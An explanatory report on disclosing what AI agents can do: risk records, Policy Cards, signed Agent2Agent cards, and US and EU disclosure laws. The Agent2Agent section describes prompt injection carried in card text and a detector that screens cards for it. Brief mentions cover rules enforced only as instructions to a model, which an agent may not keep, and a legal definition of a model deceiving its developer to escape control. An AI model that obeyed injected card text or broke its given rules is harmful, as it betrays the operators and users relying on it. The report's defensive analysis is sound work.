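Many software companies give customers a bill of materials, which lists the components in a program so that customers can check for known flaws. Such a list might show that an agent contains an email library, but not whether the agent can send mail without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar record of what an agent is allowed to do. It covers each tool's source, permissions and side effects, the scope of the agent's credentials, what the agent remembers, which actions need approval, and which events it logs and for how long. A company can mark a field as unknown. It can also give a hash of its prompt instead of the text, so that readers can see when the prompt has changed without learning a trade secret.

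Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They then took 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as destructive use of a tool, and checked whether the record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk. The record covered every category that applied, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials and 20.9% for one designed for AI models. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the same researchers chose the fields and the categories. The comparison shows that the older formats leave out most of what matters about tool access, but not that reviewers who had the record would prevent more incidents.

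The researchers also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or removing an approval step. Their program compared the old and new versions and identified every change correctly. But it checks only the records, so it would miss the change if a developer gave the real agent the database owner's credential without updating its record. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

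The record also produces a risk score out of 100, based on factors such as the agent's autonomy and its most powerful tool. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 (identical rankings would give 1), but the two formulas gave the same risk label to only 46% of the agents. A company could use the score to decide which agent to review first, but it shouldn't approve or reject an agent because of its label.

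Logging was weak throughout the sample. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0 on a 100-point scale of how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident.

### Agent cards and Policy Cards

Elsayed and Jones propose making declarations more accurate by having governance software generate an agent's card automatically. The software would take the agent's permissions directly from the platform it runs on and add the results of continual tests. This could catch a swapped database credential if the software has access to the credential's permissions. The software can't detect some credentials, such as a password that an employee has saved in a file.

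Elsayed and Jones don't define what would count as the "evidence of least privilege" that their specialists wanted on each card. Such evidence is harder to supply than a list of scopes, which shows what permissions the agent has but not whether it needs them. The shop could compare the agent's scopes with the operations its job requires, and add the dated result of a test that tries to retrieve another customer's record with the agent's credential.

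*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable card that sets rules for one deployed agent. Each rule specifies an action, when the rule applies, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The card also sets how long to keep logs and how often to review them, and every exception to a rule has an expiry date.

One of Mavračić's examples is an agent that makes payments for a bank's customers. It may pay up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed an identity check and the risk score is below 0.70. If a payment to a new payee is 1,000 or more, the agent must escalate it. It must refuse any payment if the customer failed the identity check. The bank keeps the logs for 90 days and reviews the card's risk detectors every 14 days.

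The printed rules don't cover a customer's payment of 500 to a new payee when nothing else looks suspicious. The rule that allows payments excludes new payees, and the rule that refers new payees to a person starts at 1,000. Unless another rule applies, the outcome depends on what the bank's software does by default. Mavračić provides a program that checks a card's format, dates and internal consistency, but he describes no check for missing cases.

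A Policy Card and an AgentRiskBOM record can differ for the same agent. The shop's Policy Card might forbid deleting orders while the agent's credential still permits it, so a reader needs to know both, as well as what enforces the card. Mavračić describes software that checks each action before it runs, but he also envisions agents that read the card and apply it themselves. In the second design, the rule against deletion is only an instruction to a model, like the freeze on changes at Replit.

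### Agent2Agent cards and signatures

The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, also has a machine-readable card. A company publishes the card at a standard address on its website, and other companies' agents read it to decide whether to send work there. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the card's 14 fields, eight of which are mandatory. The fields include the agent's name, description, version and "skills", meaning the abilities it advertises, not installable packages.

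The card has no field for the tools an agent uses, the credentials it holds or the actions it takes without approval. Its security fields only describe how callers log in to the agent. The omission is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their tool implementations. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a shortened version, has five fields. The shop could publish a valid card that describes its agent as answering questions about orders, even if the agent can rewrite the whole order database.

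Few companies have published these cards openly. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Their method would miss cards that companies share only in private directories.

A publisher can sign its card, though the protocol doesn't require it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, software first converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The publisher then signs those bytes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If someone alters the card afterwards, verification fails. *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that this protects against an attacker who substitutes a card to redirect calls to another server or to advertise abilities the agent lacks.

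Verification uses only the card and the keys, so it can't show whether the card describes the agent correctly. Suppose the shop signs a card whose description includes "cannot change orders", but the lookup tool connects with the database owner's credential. The signature is valid even though the description is false. A description that was true when the shop signed it could also become false a month later if a developer adds a tool. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a dishonest company can correctly sign a card that deliberately misdescribes its agent.

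They also warn that a card's text enters the context of the model that reads it, so it can carry a prompt injection. Their defence, SecCard, examines a card before the agent makes contact. With the best model they tried, it caught 97.0% of the manipulations they had inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, detection rates for nine models ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. SecCard can recognise suspicious wording, but detecting a plausible false statement about permissions requires testing the agent.

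### A specimen entry for the support agent

Suppose the shop has corrected its hurried setup and now runs the agent on a vendor's platform. A short disclosure might look like this, with an invented log period and date. Anyone could read the middle column, while the right-hand column is for the vendor's customer (here, the shop) and for a regulator investigating an incident.

| Line | Public | For the vendor's customer only |
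|---|---|---|
| Tools | Support mailbox, order database, script runner | Each connector's name and version |
| Operations | Reads mail and sends replies; looks up orders; corrects addresses before shipping; issues refunds; cannot delete mail or orders | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`; the database role's exact grants |
| Data reached | The writer's name, email address, delivery address, customer number and orders; 30 days of support mail, although the mail tool returns only the current conversation | Table and column names; the rule that matches a message to a customer |
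| Identity used | The agent's own database account and a credential for the support mailbox | Account names, the employee responsible and the credentials' expiry dates |
| Approvals | Staff approve larger refunds; replies go out without review | The refund limit and who may approve |
| Containment | Scripts run without a network connection | The container's settings |
| Logs | Every tool call, kept for 90 days | Where the logs are and who can open them |
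| Last change | 1 December 2026: shortened mail storage to 30 days | Full history, with the person who approved each change |

The shop should base the data line on what the credentials permit as well as what the tools normally return. The customer with the medical complaint can then see that the agent will be able to access her message for 30 days and that no one will review the reply.

The same format would have shown the hurried setup's broader access. The tools line would have been the same, but the operations line would have included deleting mail and changing every table, and the data line would have covered all 200,000 customers.

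A public page and a private page can easily become inconsistent. According to *A2A Protocol*, a set of online notes, Agent2Agent already lets callers retrieve an extended card with private details after they log in. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an unfinished proposal that was due to expire in September, would encode the card so that its publisher can reveal different fields to different readers.

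### What the laws require

None of the laws compared here requires a company to publish a list of an agent's tools or the permissions that govern them. The three American laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them.

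| Law | Whom it covers | Agent tools or permissions | What the public gets | What authorities get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Not mentioned | A report on each new model; large developers' safety frameworks | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Since 1 January 2026 |
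| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Not mentioned | As in California | As in California, plus ownership and contact details | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Not mentioned | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | Partly from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that provide such models in the EU | How a model interacts with outside software | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
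| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly companies that provide systems for listed uses, such as hiring | How a system interacts with outside software, and human oversight | Registration details for many systems | Technical documentation | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law took effect first, on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report has seven items:

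- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed have the same seven items. A developer could complete all seven without naming any tools. It might mention agents under intended uses, but writing "coding and office work" there would probably be enough.

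Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which all three laws define as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Illinois law as enacted, *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps that threshold. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an assessment may well discuss what a model could do with a command line. But the laws exclude harm a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it.

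Most harm from badly chosen permissions would fall far below these laws' reporting threshold. They require developers to report incidents involving death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. If the support agent sent a stranger the shop's entire customer table, the model's developer would not normally have to report it. Data breach laws may still apply, and outsiders learned from a breach filing in Maine how many people the Instagram account takeovers affected.

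The reporting duty also covers only new or modified models, so a developer can change an agent's permissions alone without filing a report. A change like Claude Code's switch to an automatic reviewer would not require one.

State authorities receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must normally send them a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Outsiders know little about these internal systems, so the summaries could be valuable, but they don't have to list tools. Frontier developers must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states exempt these reports and summaries from public records requests.

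The rules on redaction would suit a disclosure of tool access. A developer may remove details from a published document to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Where possible, it must describe what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. Under the same rule, the shop could state in its public entry that a refund limit exists without giving the amount.

Illinois goes further than the other two states on verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties on audits and safety frameworks begin in January 2028. The version the senate passed gives auditors access to unredacted documents and requires developers to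 publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments. But an auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, so the audit may not cover an agent's permissions if the framework doesn't.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of tool access. A company that provides a general-purpose model must give certain information to the businesses that build on it, including, where relevant, how the model can interact with external software. A vendor building a support agent for a shop could learn from this how the model calls tools, but not what the agent may do with them, because that depends on choices the vendor and the shop make later.

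The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists tool access among the sources of risk that developers should consider. Developers report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office but publish only summaries, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code therefore doesn't give users the information they need to judge a particular agent.

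For high-risk systems, the documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside software and how people oversee it. Mavračić links the sections of a Policy Card to these requirements and to the Act's rules on monitoring a system after release. These links help readers find the relevant rule but don't prove compliance, because the validator checks only that the card cites at least one clause. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

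A shop's customer-support agent would not normally count as high-risk. The Act requires that people dealing with the agent can tell it is an AI system, but the shop doesn't have to tell them which of their records the agent can open.

### Companies that build on others' models

Most companies that build agents fall outside the American laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on models that others developed. The California and Illinois definitions have the same result because they also depend on who trained the model. A company that gives an existing model a little extra training should also fall outside the laws, because the definitions refer to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

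The shop therefore has no duty to disclose anything under these three laws, and neither does its platform vendor if the vendor uses another company's model. A company that trains frontier models and also sells agents is covered, but its reports are about the models. In the EU, a company that builds an agent on another company's model doesn't take on the model provider's duties unless it substantially modifies the model. It may still have duties as a system provider, but these are demanding only if the system is high-risk.

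New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. The RAISE Act allows the state office that administers it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office might require frontier developers to publish the default tools and permissions of their own agents. But the act covers only frontier developers, so the requirement could not apply to a shop or vendor that builds on another company's model.
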